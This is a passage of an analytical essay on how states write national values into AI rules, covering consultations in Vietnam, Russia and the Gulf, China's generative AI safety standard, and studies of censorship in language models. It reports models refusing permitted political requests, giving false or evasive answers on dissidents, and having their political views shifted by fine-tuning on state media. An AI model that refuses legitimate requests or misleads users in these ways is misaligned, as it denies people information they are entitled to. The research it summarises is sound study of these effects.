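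The labour ministry had drafted a regulation to protect workers from hazardous chemicals. Between October 2014 and January 2015, research teams working with VCCI visited 1,200 firms in and around Hanoi that handled such chemicals. Malesky and Taussig had randomly assigned the firms to three groups. A control group of 388 watched a video about VCCI's work with the government. Another 295 received the draft and watched a video explaining eleven of its clauses. The remaining 517 received the same information, and the visitors also asked them what they thought of each clause and how to improve it.

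About a year later, chemical safety auditors who did not know the purpose of the study returned to the 830 firms that were still willing to take part. They repeated a question from the first visit, on whether officials understood businesses like theirs well enough to regulate them. Malesky and Taussig had kept the question narrow because they expected preference falsification if it seemed to be about Communist Party rule. Agreement rose from 49.8 to 73.4 percent among firms invited to comment, and from 52.4 to 69.2 percent among the rest. The estimated effect of the invitation is the difference between the two increases:

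(73.4 − 49.8) − (69.2 − 52.4) = 6.8 percentage points

The auditors then asked to see the factory floor, and 38 percent of firms refused. Firms that had been invited to comment were 8 to 10 percentage points more likely to let them in. Information alone made no clear difference. Access is better evidence than the survey answers because admitting an inspector has a downside for a firm, though Malesky and Taussig had not listed access as an outcome in their preregistered plan.

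Invited firms also complied with more of the relevant clauses, 42 percent against 36 percent in the control group. These figures count every firm that refused an inspection as complying with nothing, so part of the gap reflects the difference in how many firms allowed inspections. Malesky and Taussig calculate that the effect remains if the refusing firms were at most half as likely to comply as the others.

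Inviting firms to comment increased compliance even though it hardly changed the regulation. Only 28 percent of the invited firms made a usable comment, and Malesky and Taussig trace changes directly to firms' comments in just three cases. The effect on compliance was larger when they excluded the firms that had made usable comments. Of the invited firms, 91 percent agreed that commenting had improved their opinion of the regulation.

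This supports part of the display view, but it does not show that listening is useless. All the firms faced the same final regulation, so the experiment could not test whether a better regulation would have increased compliance further. The invited firms also received a report on what the drafters had changed, which the CAC does not give its commenters.

A notice on a ministry's website would probably not have the same effect. A partly state-funded body led by Party members sent a visitor to these firms' offices, yet a year later only 58 percent of the invited firms remembered hearing of the draft.

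### Russia's sovereign models

Russia's Ministry of Digital Development opened its draft AI law for comment on 18 March 2026, on the government's portal for draft regulations. Digital Policy Alert's *Bill on Supporting the Development of Artificial Intelligence Technologies* dates the next step to 15 April, which suggests people had about four weeks to comment. The bill reached the State Duma, the lower house of parliament, on 25 June. The Duma passed it in three readings on 7 and 8 July, according to Meduza's *Russia’s State Duma passes law regulating AI* (2026).

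The law creates special categories for foundation models, the large general-purpose models that companies use to build chatbots and other products. The government can reserve certain uses for models in these categories, and their developers can get state support. The requirements changed considerably after March. www1.ru (2026) summarised the original draft, and Meduza's *Russia revises AI regulation bill* (2026) described the revision.

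| Subject | Draft, March 2026 | Text passed by the Duma, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | AI in general | Mainly large foundation models |
| Special categories | Sovereign, national and trusted models | Sovereign and national models |
| National models | Made entirely in Russia from Russian data | May include foreign components |
| AI-made content | Compulsory labels | Large platforms must let users add labels |
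| Start date | 1 September 2027 | 1 September 2026, with labelling from 1 March 2027 |
| Traditional values | Respect for them | Respect for them |

Large Russian companies and business associations had criticised the draft, and Meduza reports that the drafters accepted only some of their objections. One critic was the oil company Rosneft, whose head, Igor Sechin, is close to President Vladimir Putin. Rosneft doubted that Russian developers could build such models at all, according to *Inside Russia's "Sovereign AI" Plan*, in which the Ukrainian outlet United24 Media summarises a report in The Moscow Times. A company with such connections hardly needs a public portal to be heard, so its complaint is little evidence of how useful the comment period was to anyone else.

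The final categories suit Russia's largest AI developers. An industry source told the news outlet RBC that the model from Sberbank, a state bank, met the criteria for a sovereign model, and that the one from Yandex, a technology company, counted as national. Yandex would have struggled to qualify if national models had still needed to be entirely Russian. This doesn't prove that Yandex asked for the change, since officials also needed a category that some existing model could fill.

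Business did not get everything it wanted. The start date moved a year earlier, which left less than two months after the Duma's vote for the upper house and the president to approve the law before it was due to take effect. People outside the industry did worse. Readers and viewers lost the guarantee that AI-made content would be labelled, and the law lets developers train models on publicly available copyrighted work without asking its owners.

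The clause on respect for "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values" had also drawn questions during the consultation, but it remained. Both kinds of model must pass a check for compliance with Russian law and these values, according to *Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma*, a note by the law firm Lidings. Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko had said that AI models must fully comply with them, Interfax (2026) reported.

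An analysis in Small Wars Journal (2026) traces the clause to Russian military thinking. It argues that the Defence Ministry's main journal has treated the formation of values as a security battlefield since at least 2014, and that this doctrine began as a response to the mass protests of 2011 and 2012. If so, commenters had little chance of removing the clause, because the leadership would have seen it as a matter of national defence. The clause's survival fits this explanation, but it would also fit officials copying a phrase the government already used elsewhere.

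The values check is in some tension with the looser rules on foreign components. A developer may base a national model on a foreign model with an open licence, and Denuo, another law firm, notes that Russian businesses often build on the Chinese model families Qwen and DeepSeek. So a model whose original developers worked under China's core socialist values could qualify as a Russian national model if it passes the check for Russian values.

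### Kazakhstan and the Gulf

Kazakhstan's parliament adopted an AI law on 29 October 2025, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Kazakhstan Adopts AI Law*. The president signed it on 17 November, the date on the official text (Republic of Kazakhstan, *On Artificial Intelligence*, 2025), and it took effect on 18 January 2026.

Kazakhstan has a public portal for draft laws, but there is no good evidence of who commented on its AI bill or for how long. The best-documented change came from within the state, when the Senate returned the bill to the lower house with several key amendments and the lower house approved them, according to Kupbayeva's *Kazakhstan’s Parliament passes Artificial Intelligence law*. The law may still serve citizens. They should be told when AI has influenced a decision and may ask for an explanation, according to the ministry's account in The Astana Times' *Kazakhstan Adopts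 Central Asia’s First AI Law*. The main principles reported in Orda.kz's *Kazakhstan Adopts First Law Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, such as fairness, transparency and human well-being, could come from almost any country's AI law.

Saudi Arabia ran a much more visible consultation, though on a subject that matters less to most of its citizens. Its communications regulator accepted comments on a draft Global AI Hub Law from 14 April to 14 May 2025, according to its notice (CST, 2025). People could respond through Istitlaa, an official platform launched in 2021 for consultations on laws and regulations.

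Saudi Arabia's draft Global AI Hub Law is about data centres, and O'Connell, a lawyer, points out in *KSA* that AI appears only in its title. The draft would let foreign governments and companies operate "hubs" on Saudi soil, including private hubs run solely by another state, as DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia introduces a draft Global AI Hub Law* (2025) explains. Saudi ministers could end these arrangements to protect the kingdom's security and sovereignty, according to Reed Smith's *A new framework for data embassies*. The draft therefore protects the state's political interest in controlling its territory, not in controlling what an AI system may tell people.

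Alriyadh Daily's *CST Publishes a Public Consultation for the Global AI Hub Law* reports that the regulator invited comments from investors and the general public "from various countries". Consulting foreign investors makes sense because the law is meant to attract their money and they can decline to invest. A Saudi citizen who dislikes the plan has no comparable leverage. It is unknown whether investors changed anything, as neither a final law nor the comments appear to be public. Middle East AI News' *Saudi regulator opens consultation on Global AI Hub Law* calls Istitlaa "invaluable" in shaping earlier technology laws but gives no example of a clause that changed.

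The United Arab Emirates has so far had very little AI legislation to comment on. CMS's *AI laws and regulation in United Arab Emirates* lists no dedicated AI law in force. Latham & Watkins summarise the twelve principles of a non-binding charter from June 2024. They include safety, privacy and "peaceful coexistence with AI", but none refers to Emirati or Islamic values. On 14 June 2026 the prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced a new federal authority for AI and data that reports directly to the Cabinet, according to Morgan Lewis' *UAE Establishes Federal Authority for Artificial Intelligence and Data* (2026).

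There is no clear record of an open comment period on either the charter or the new authority, though officials may well have consulted companies privately. Contractors are the outsiders with the most visible role. Middle East AI News' *UAE unveils regulatory intelligence ecosystem whitepaper* reports that the Cabinet's secretariat wrote a white paper on using AI to make and update laws with Presight, an Abu Dhabi technology company, and the accounting and consulting firm PwC. PwC is also helping to design the system, according to UAE Legislation, the government's legislation website. A consulting firm may therefore have more influence on how Emirati laws are written than any resident who wants to comment on them.

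### Who had the most visible effect

| State | Law or policy | Time for public comment | Known participants | National values in the text | Most visible effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnam | AI law, December 2025 | 21 days | Local and foreign companies, lawyers, scholars | "Cultural values", not defined | Local firms |
| Kazakhstan | AI law, November 2025 | No clear record | Members of both houses of parliament | None among the main reported principles | Officials |
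| Russia | AI law, passed by the Duma in July 2026 | About four weeks | Large companies and business associations | Traditional values, with a check on some models | Officials on values, local firms on technical duties |
| Saudi Arabia | Draft Global AI Hub Law, April 2025 | 30 days | Not public | Sovereignty and security | Unknown; foreign investors were the main audience |
| United Arab Emirates | AI charter, 2024, and new authority, 2026 | No clear record | Consultants, on how laws are made | None in the charter | Officials |

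Russia comes closest to the Chinese pattern, because its technical duties were loosened and its values clause stayed the same. Vietnam fits the pattern less closely. Companies gained there too, but the values clause was always vague. The most political change in Vietnam removed limits on surveillance, and the CAC's main AI rules never contained such limits.

Foreign investors had some visible effect only in Vietnam, where the final law matches EuroCham's request on scope. Ranking local firms above them is a close judgment, based mainly on the looser checks before release, which foreign companies also wanted, and the local-presence requirements, which foreign companies failed to remove.

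Citizens had no visible effect in any of the five states, but the evidence is biased against finding one. Companies and lobby groups publish their submissions to impress members and clients, while comments that individuals submit through government portals usually leave no public record. Vietnamese or Russian officials may have received thousands of such comments and acted on a few. But the decisions that mattered most to ordinary people, on biometric surveillance in Vietnam and on labelling in Russia, both went against them.

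## How written rules become the behaviour of AI models

Article 4 of China's generative AI rules requires providers and users to uphold core socialist values. The official list contains twelve values, including democracy, harmony, patriotism and friendliness, but the rules don't explain how a company could tell whether a chatbot's answers uphold them. Singer and Sheehan point out that the rules gave companies no benchmarks or testing procedures. TC260, the CAC's technical standards group, supplied them several months later.

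### Turning the clause into a standard

TC260 released a preliminary draft in October 2023, two months after the rules took effect, and published the finished technical document, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), in February 2024. By May 2024 it was asking for feedback on a version meant to become a national standard, which CSET, an American research centre, translated as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)*. The final text, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, took effect on 1 November 2025.

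This is a recommended standard, so companies have no formal duty to follow it. But its introduction describes it as a basis for filing, registering and testing AI services that can sway public opinion, and the CAC doesn't let companies launch those services without filing. A company that ignored the standard would presumably struggle to get a chatbot approved.

Forty-one organisations drafted the standard. Twenty-three are companies, including Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek, and most of the others are universities and state bodies, among them a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. None of the forty-one represents consumers or workers. TC260 asks for feedback on its drafts, but mostly people who have to comply with the standard will comment on a text about sampling rates and classification models.

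Democracies have a similar problem. Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, observe that almost every government that regulates AI has turned to outside standards bodies for the technical details, and that many of these details are choices about values. They call the result a democratic deficit, because private experts make decisions that citizens can't hold anyone to account for. They think China doesn't face this problem in the same form, since its government has much more influence over industry. That is a fair point about who controls the companies, but it doesn't give Chinese citizens any more say in the decisions.

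### What counts as a violation

The standard lists 31 risks that companies must look for in training data and in a model's answers. Eight of them define a violation of core socialist values:

- inciting people to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system
- endangering national security and interests or harming the country's image
- inciting separatism, or undermining national unity and social stability
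- promoting terrorism or extremism
- promoting ethnic hatred
- promoting violence, obscenity or pornography
- spreading false and harmful information
- anything else that laws and administrative regulations prohibit

This is close to the list of banned content in Article 4. None of the eight categories covers whether an answer is friendly or promotes equality, and the bans on the first three protect the state. An engineer therefore upholds the twelve values by avoiding these eight kinds of content.

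The other 23 risks are less distinctively Chinese. They include nine kinds of discrimination, violations of copyright and trade secrets, and harm to people's health, reputation or privacy. The last two risks, which apply to sensitive services such as medical information, are answers that are badly wrong and answers that are no use to the person asking.

The standard also tells companies to bring answers closer to "common scientific knowledge and mainstream perception". This is sensible for a question about vaccines but more contentious for one about the 1989 Tiananmen protests, because China's censors strongly influence which views are mainstream.

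### The numbers a company has to meet

Controls begin before training. A company randomly samples each data source, such as a website, and may not collect from it if more than 5 percent of the sample is illegal or "unhealthy". It samples again after collection and then filters everything it keeps. If it uses foreign data, it must combine them "reasonably" with domestic data, though the standard gives no ratio.

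The 5 percent limit can also exclude permitted content. If 6 percent of the articles on a foreign news site criticise the Communist Party in ways the standard forbids, the company cannot train on any of the site, including the other 94 percent, which might be about football or interest rates. It can still train on a site with 4 percent, except for any articles the filters remove.

Companies can make a model safer by training it with examples of good and bad answers. Human annotators prepare these examples, and at least one reviewer must approve each one. The company then tests the trained model.

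| What the company checks | Size of the check | Result required |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered training data, by hand | At least 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | At least 96% acceptable |
| Filtered training data, by software | At least 10% of each type | At least 98% acceptable |
| The model's answers | At least 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 or more | At least 90% free of all 31 risks |
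| Questions the model should refuse | At least 300 from a bank of 500 or more | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | At least 300 from a bank of 500 or more | No more than 5% refused |

A model could fail about half of the political questions and still meet the 90 percent pass rate, if it got everything else right. The bank needs at least 50 questions on each of the eight risks to core socialist values, or 400 out of 2,000. With that minimum, a random sample of 1,000 questions would include about 200 of these, and a model may fail 100 questions in total. The refusal test closes much of this gap, because it covers only those eight risks and the nine kinds of discrimination and allows just 15 mistakes in 300 questions.

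The last row of the table stops companies from refusing to discuss China. Its questions must cover the country's political system, beliefs, culture, ethnic groups, history and heroes, as well as subjects like gender and health. The standard allows refusals only for questions that are obviously extreme or meant to draw out illegal content, and "all other questions shall be answered". A chatbot therefore has to talk about Chinese history without harming the country's image, and the easiest way to do that is to give the official account.

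The standard doesn't contain the test questions. Each company builds its own question banks, updates them at least monthly, and writes the guide its staff use to judge the answers. Much of the content of "core socialist values" is therefore in company files that neither the public nor competitors can read. The regulator also tests the models, which limits the companies' discretion.

### Filing and approval

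A company whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people files it through the local branch of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). An app that only uses a model filed by someone else goes through a simpler local registration. According to the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), companies had filed 1,245 services and registered 955 apps by 31 October 2026. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reported a total of 748 filed services at the end of 2025, 446 of them filed that year. Filings in the first ten months of 2026 therefore exceeded those for all of 2025.

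Filing works more like a licence than paperwork. Developers have to disclose how they manage risks, protect data and moderate content, and the CAC may take down services that skip the process, according to the legal guide Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026). Regulators can also inspect a service that is already running. Sun and Zeng note that the final rules require a company under inspection to explain its training data, annotation rules and algorithms and to provide technical and data support.

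Officials seem to want companies to pass. GMT8 Press (2026) reported from a city press conference that Beijing had introduced one-to-one guidance and cut the average filing time from four months to two. Singer and Sheehan also see a trend towards simpler compliance, although they think Chinese AI companies still face perhaps the heaviest burden in the world.

The CAC appears least flexible on political content. Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), cite a Carnegie Endowment report that specialised CAC teams audited models with a strong focus on politically sensitive questions. From April to July 2025, the CAC also ran a campaign against AI misuse. It publicly reported that, as a result, the model developer BaiChuan had stopped using questionable data sources and the security company 360 had become better at blocking politically sensitive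 and pornographic content.

### Filters on the running service

Even a well-trained model sometimes gives an answer it shouldn't, so companies add filters around it. The standard calls for a list of at least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly, with at least 200 for each risk to core socialist values and at least 100 for each kind of discrimination. Companies must use keywords, classification models or other means to screen what users type. They must also suspend service to people who repeatedly enter forbidden material, and employ enough staff to monitor the service. A model that runs on a phone needs its own keyword library, and safety logs that it can upload when the phone is online.

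In manual tests, Pan and Xu found censorship of single answers, whole conversations and accounts. Baidu's Ernie Bot, for example, responded to some questions by suggesting a change of subject, then erased the conversation from the user's history.

### How Chinese models answer political questions

Pan and Xu compared Chinese and foreign models using 145 questions they wrote about Chinese politics. They drew on Human Rights Watch reports from 2015 to 2022, Chinese Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually, and events that censors had suppressed on social media. Some of these events came from King and colleagues' research on deleted posts.

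The researchers put the questions to nine models, four Chinese and five American, some in 2023 and some in 2025. They usually asked each question in 100 separate conversations. The table gives the results for questions in Chinese.

| Model | Year tested | Refused to answer | Completely inaccurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan | 2023 | 60% | 8% |
| DeepSeek | 2025 | 36% | 22% |
| Ernie Bot | 2023 | 32% | Between 8% and 22% |
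| ChatGLM | 2023 | 10% | 8% |
| Five American models | 2023 and 2025 | 0–3% | 6–10% (GPT models only) |

The gap in refusals is large, even for ChatGLM. The gap in accuracy is less consistent. BaiChuan and ChatGLM made serious errors about as often as the GPT models, but more than a fifth of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate.

One Chinese model wrongly described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize winner who died in Chinese custody, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons technology. Another response questioned whether Wei Jingsheng was a democracy activist, citing a lack of official information in China to confirm it. A model asked about internet censorship answered that the government manages the internet according to law, without mentioning that foreign websites are blocked. Chinese models also gave shorter answers on average, even when Pan and Xu excluded refusals.

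The researchers chose most of the questions for their sensitivity, so these figures don't describe ordinary use. The models are also old. Whether newer Chinese models are more open is uncertain, but Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI powered censorship system* (2025) cites research by Alex Colville of the China Media Project that seemed to show censorship tightening.

### Rules, training text and company choice

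A Chinese model could avoid a question because its developer trained it to, because its training data contained little on the subject except official accounts, or because the developer was more cautious than the rules require.

Pan and Xu think deliberate compliance is an important part of the explanation. They selected 30 less sensitive questions, on subjects such as regulations and top leaders, and found that Chinese models refused far fewer of these. If the models were less capable, or their users wanted something different, the gap should have been similar on all subjects. Chinese models also refused many questions in English. Every model refused more often in Chinese than in English, but the language made much less difference than where the developer was based.

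The test with less sensitive questions does not rule out the training-text explanation. Pan and Xu confirmed that a subject was less sensitive by checking that information about it was available on Baidu, a censored search engine, and Chinese training text would also be fullest on those subjects. The form of the answers is better evidence, because a model that had never read about a dissident would be more likely to invent something than to apologise and decline. Refusals therefore point to deliberate training or filters, while an error like the one about Liu Xiaobo could come from those or from the training text.

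Pan and Xu tested a version of ChatGLM released before the generative AI rules took effect. It refused much less often than the Chinese models released afterwards, which suggests that the rules may have increased refusals. But this is only one model, and its academic origins could also explain the difference. Pan and Xu say their study can't prove that the rules caused the refusals.

Company choice is hard to separate from compliance, because the rules let companies decide how to comply. Even among the three Chinese models released after the rules, refusals ranged from 32 to 60 percent. The standard also doesn't seem to require some of the refusals. DeepSeek declined to give Pan and Xu travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, possibly because of nearby inscriptions praising Mao, and regulators probably didn't ask for that. An embarrassing answer about Mao is riskier for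 a company than an unnecessary refusal, so it errs towards refusing. The 5 percent limit on unnecessary refusals may be an attempt to correct this.

### Influence through training text

Censorship and propaganda can also influence models that Chinese rules don't govern. Developers everywhere train on internet text, and much of the Chinese-language text on politics comes from state media or has passed through censors.

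*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents six studies of this influence. Osmonbekov (2026) reports the main figures in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’*, an article for *Fortune*. The researchers identified more than three million Chinese-language documents in CulturaX, an open dataset that developers use for training. American models could complete distinctive phrases from state-coordinated media 3 to 10 percent of the time, a sign that the phrases were in the models' training data.

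The researchers tested the effect of such text by further training Llama 2, an open-weight model from the American company Meta whose original training data included little or no Chinese state media, on 6,400 state-scripted news items. Nearly 80 percent of the time, the retrained model's answers were more favourable to Beijing than the original's. The original model had called China an autocracy, but after training on 64,000 items, it described China as a democracy and mentioned the Party's idea of "people's democracy".

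The researchers couldn't retrain the commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic, so they asked the models the same political questions in Chinese and English. If the language made no difference, the Chinese answer should have been more favourable about half the time.

| Model | Chinese answer more favourable to China's leaders and institutions |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 68.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.6% |
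| GPT-4o | 84.0% |
| Claude Opus | 88.2% |

The comparison between languages can't show on its own that state media caused the difference. People who write in Chinese may sincerely think better of China's government than people who write in English, and a model would learn that too. The Llama experiment shows that state media can have this effect, but it used state media in concentrated form, whereas commercial models are trained on it mixed with everything else. In a further audit of 37 countries, models tended to describe those with less press freedom more favourably in the country's main language than in English, which makes an explanation peculiar to China less likely.

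Newer models may have absorbed more of this material. Messing, a co-author, later found that current models complete state-media phrases substantially more often than the models in the original study did. But larger models tend to memorise more of everything, so this doesn't necessarily mean that propaganda now influences their answers more. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* found signs of censorship bias in every model it tested. Its classifier could tell sanitised from unsanitised Chinese text with 91 percent accuracy.

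State media can shape a model's political answers through its training data, and this route does not involve public comment. A citizen could persuade the CAC to rewrite its AI rules and still get political answers from a model trained on the *People's Daily*. Waight and colleagues worry that this gives governments another reason to control their media, since doing so can also influence foreign models.

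### What American models refuse

American models refused almost none of Pan and Xu's questions, but those questions cover topics sensitive to the Chinese government, so the result doesn't show that the models are neutral. They look less neutral on a test built around other governments.

Meta's Oversight Board, which independently reviews the company's content decisions, had researchers in Australia ask ten models for political criticism. Osmonbekov reports that the models came from Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and DeepSeek, the only Chinese developer. On average, they refused 34 percent of requests about China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand, Turkey and Cambodia, which restrict political speech, compared with 14 percent of requests about five freer countries. The restrictive countries' speech laws don't apply in Australia, so local law can't explain the difference.

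Refusals differed widely between companies, which the averages do not show. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused nothing. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a protest flyer about each of Xi Jinping, the Saudi crown prince and Thailand's king, but produced every flyer about Donald Trump and King Charles. Google's Gemini 3 Pro refused three of five about Xi and all five about Cambodia's king. Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning mentioned criminal restrictions or laws against insulting the monarch in nearly all its refusals about Thailand and Cambodia.

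It isn't clear that anyone at these companies chose this behaviour. A developer may have trained a model to be careful about illegal requests, and the model may then have applied foreign speech laws to users in a country where those laws have no force. Either way, the two models with no refusals suggest that developers could change this. Anthropic has reported a score of 94 percent on its own test of political even-handedness, but writing such a test also involves a choice about values, much as writing question banks does for Chinese companies.

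### What travels with an open-weight model

The standard covers services for the public in mainland China, so an American company that runs a Chinese model for American customers has no duties under it. But a Chinese developer has little reason to train one model for its home market and another for export. The model used abroad may therefore still reflect whatever the developer did during training to satisfy the CAC.

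American companies now use these models widely. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint investigation on 20 November 2026. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, summarises the reasons for adoption as low cost, easy customisation and good performance. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) gives details of three companies:

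| Company | Chinese models | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Airbnb | Customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen, on servers in the United States | About 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts; summaries of about 250,000 support cases and calls a day |
| DoorDash | 25 model families approved and deployed | Various; replacing one model could take six months |
| Anysphere, maker of Cursor | A base model from Moonshot AI | The foundation of Composer 2, its flagship coding model |

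The committees' Republican chairmen wrote that each adapted model carries "the original model's training and behavior" into other products. This is partly right. A company that downloads the model also gets the effects of selecting the training data and training the model to refuse, because those effects are in the weights. The keyword lists, account suspensions and erased conversations are part of the Chinese service and do not apply when someone runs the weights elsewhere.

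Further training can change what a model has learned, so "behaviour" is the weaker half of the chairmen's claim. In the Llama experiment, a few thousand examples were enough to shift a model's political answers. But Airbnb presumably trains its models on data about guests and bookings, and has little reason to correct what they learned about Taiwan. Much of the original political behaviour seems likely to survive this kind of training, though the evidence is indirect and the effect probably differs between models and methods.

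A model's influence on values also depends on what people use it for. Liu Xiaobo will rarely come up when a guest asks for a refund, and a slanted view of Chinese history should make little difference to a summary of a phone call. The chairmen's warnings are mostly about commercial dependence and cybersecurity. The influence is likely to be greater in search engines, classrooms and research tools. Pan and Xu mention concerns about GeoGPT, a chatbot for geologists built on Qwen. Chinese speakers outside China are probably more exposed than other users, since models tend to be more restrictive and more favourable to Beijing in Chinese.

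Users often can't tell which model they are using. Cursor's customers only learned that Composer 2 was built on a Chinese model after an independent developer identified it. The chairmen want an "AI bill of materials" that would let buyers trace a product's models. China already does something similar for its own public. The Cyberspace Administration of China tells apps to display the name and filing number of the model they use.

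## Variety among states and variety among people

China's AI rules require core socialist values, and Russia's require traditional spiritual and moral values. If every state required its own values, AI would vary a good deal around the world. That variety might not amount to value pluralism, which here means that AI leaves room for the different values people reasonably hold and does not impose one set. A state that writes its own values into AI resists pressure from abroad, but it may also override the values of many of its own people.

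### The case for national values

China has made the fullest official case for variety among states. The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), issued by its Ministry of Foreign Affairs, calls on countries to respect each other's sovereignty and to "strictly abide by their laws" when supplying AI abroad. It opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion or to interfere in other countries' "social systems and social order". It also calls for every country to have an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever its size, strength or social system.

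Later proposals put more weight on culture and development. The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, supports countries, especially poorer ones, in developing AI "in line with their national conditions", and calls for more diverse training data to preserve the diversity of human civilisation. In April 2026, a group of Chinese science associations published an initiative. Sixteen organisations drafted it, according to Digital Watch's *China science groups release global AI governance initiative*. China Daily reported that it calls on developers to uphold common human values while respecting differences in countries' histories.

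One argument behind these texts is self-determination. People generally care about living under institutions they recognise as their own, and they can resent even a good rule if it comes from abroad. The other argument is that AI without national rules would reflect the values of the few countries whose companies build it.

Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) provide evidence for this second argument in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*. They put questions from international opinion surveys to a chat model made by their employer, Anthropic. Its answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. When the questions were asked in Russian, Chinese or Turkish, the answers were still not closest to those of people who speak these languages. The model was trained mostly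 on English text and on feedback from North Americans.

This was a single model from 2023, and it did not represent Americans' views very well either. On a question about choosing between a good democracy and a strong economy, it gave the economy a probability of 1.35 percent. In the surveys, 41 percent of Americans chose the economy, as did 49 percent of people in Turkey and 83 percent in Russia. A model can therefore lean towards one country's views and still fail to reflect those of a large share of its people.

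Fung and Etienne defend national differences on philosophical grounds. They argue that ethics "is not consensual", because people from different moral traditions ask different questions and can mean different things by the same word. For example, fairness in European AI principles is about protecting members of particular groups, while in Chinese principles it is about reducing regional disparities and upgrading all industries. A single global rule on "fairness" would hide this disagreement or settle it in one side's favour.

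Fung and Etienne usually treat a people as having one view, and this is the weak point. They write that Chinese citizens readily accept the state's access to their data, but Lao Dongyan and many other critics of the national network identity did not. Culture also explains less than it seems. Fung and Etienne themselves point out that people in Japan, which shares much of China's Buddhist and Confucian heritage, have relatively little trust in their government.

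China doesn't argue that each country's AI rules should be completely separate. The 2023 initiative appeals to humanity's common values, which it lists as "peace, development, equity, justice, democracy, and freedom", and calls for respect for the rights of "various groups". Tsinghua CISS's *China's vision for global AI governance*, a July 2026 defence of China's approach, warns that global governance cannot succeed if every country builds "an entirely separate rulebook". So many of the words are shared, and the dispute is largely about who may interpret them for the people of each country.

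### Counting people instead of states

Suppose there are two states of 100 people each. In both, 60 people prefer rule A and 40 prefer rule B.

| Arrangement | People who get the rule they prefer |
|---|---|
| Both states adopt A | 60 + 60 = 120 |
| One state adopts A, and the other's rulers impose B | 60 + 40 = 100 |
| Each person chooses, where the rule allows it | 200 |

The second arrangement has the most variety among states but satisfies the fewest people. Someone who compared only the two rulebooks would think it respected difference.

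The result changes if the populations differ. If 60 people in the second state preferred B, separate rules would satisfy 120 people and a common rule only 100. Different national rules therefore serve people when they reflect real differences in what populations prefer. This is hard to check in states where people have reason to hide their preferences.

The example is limited because it counts how many people prefer each option but not how much the choice affects them. A might be slightly more convenient for the 60 but shut the other 40 out of a service they depend on. A fair ruler might then choose B, much as constitutions in democracies protect minorities from majorities. Imposing B is not always wrong, but the 60 could reasonably ask for an explanation.

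### Rawls on societies without elections

In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), the American philosopher John Rawls argued that liberal democracies should tolerate some societies, which he called "decent", that respect their members without giving them equal votes. By toleration he meant accepting these peoples as equal members of international society, as well as refraining from sanctions.

A decent people has no aggressive aims, and its law secures a short list of human rights. These are the means of subsistence and security, freedom from slavery and forced occupation, enough liberty of conscience to ensure freedom of religion and thought, personal property, and similar treatment of similar cases. Officials must sincerely and not unreasonably believe that the law follows an idea of the common good, and must be willing to defend the law in public.

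Rawls also required a "decent consultation hierarchy", a set of bodies that represent the groups people belong to. His example is Kazanistan, an imaginary Muslim country where only Muslims can hold the highest offices, but other religions flourish and people practice them without fear. Its rulers make the final decisions after consulting every group.

People in such a society may dissent, and officials owe them a "conscientious reply" that addresses the objection. Officials may not refuse to listen because they think the dissenters are incompetent. Rawls thought this would make the regime merely paternalistic. Dissenters who are still unsatisfied can explain why and protest again, and officials then owe them a fuller answer. Dissent has to stay within the society's basic idea of justice, but it can still change a great deal. In Kazanistan, dissent led to reforms in the role of women after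 judges agreed that the old norms did not fit the country's own idea of justice.

Rawls gave several reasons for tolerating decent nonliberal societies. He argued that liberals who say every nonliberal society deserves sanctions are assuming what they need to prove. He also thought that contempt from outside wounds people's self-respect and causes resentment, while a society that receives respect is more likely to reform itself. He compared peoples to churches, noting that a government can consult the Catholic and Congregational churches as equals even though only the Catholic one is hierarchical. He accepted that decent societies are not fully just by liberal standards, but thought mutual respect among peoples mattered more.

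Many philosophers disagree. In his theory of justice for a single country, Rawls imagined people choosing principles from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own place in society. *The Incoherence between Rawls's Theories of Justice* points out that his international version has representatives of peoples instead of persons. Each of the two states in the example would send one representative. The two could agree that each state should keep its own rule, but neither would speak for the 60 people living under a rule they don't want.

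*Defense of Rawls* responds to Gillian Brock, Charles Beitz and Thomas Pogge, who argue that the principles chosen for one country should also be chosen for the world. Another objection to Rawls is that he permits oppression. *Toleration, Decency and Self-Determination in The Law of Peoples* replies that a state can use its power to curtail differences without oppressing anyone. This seems right in some cases, since an established church need not persecute other religions. But outsiders need some way to recognise oppression, and they learn little from the silence of people who are afraid to complain.

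Critics also doubt that decent societies exist. If only liberal democracies have reliably protected even Rawls's short list of rights, there may be none. Rawls replied that he was asking whether we can coherently imagine such a society and whether it would deserve toleration. He conceded that if hierarchical regimes were nearly always oppressive, this would make the case for liberal democracy. His argument therefore does not show that any existing government is decent.

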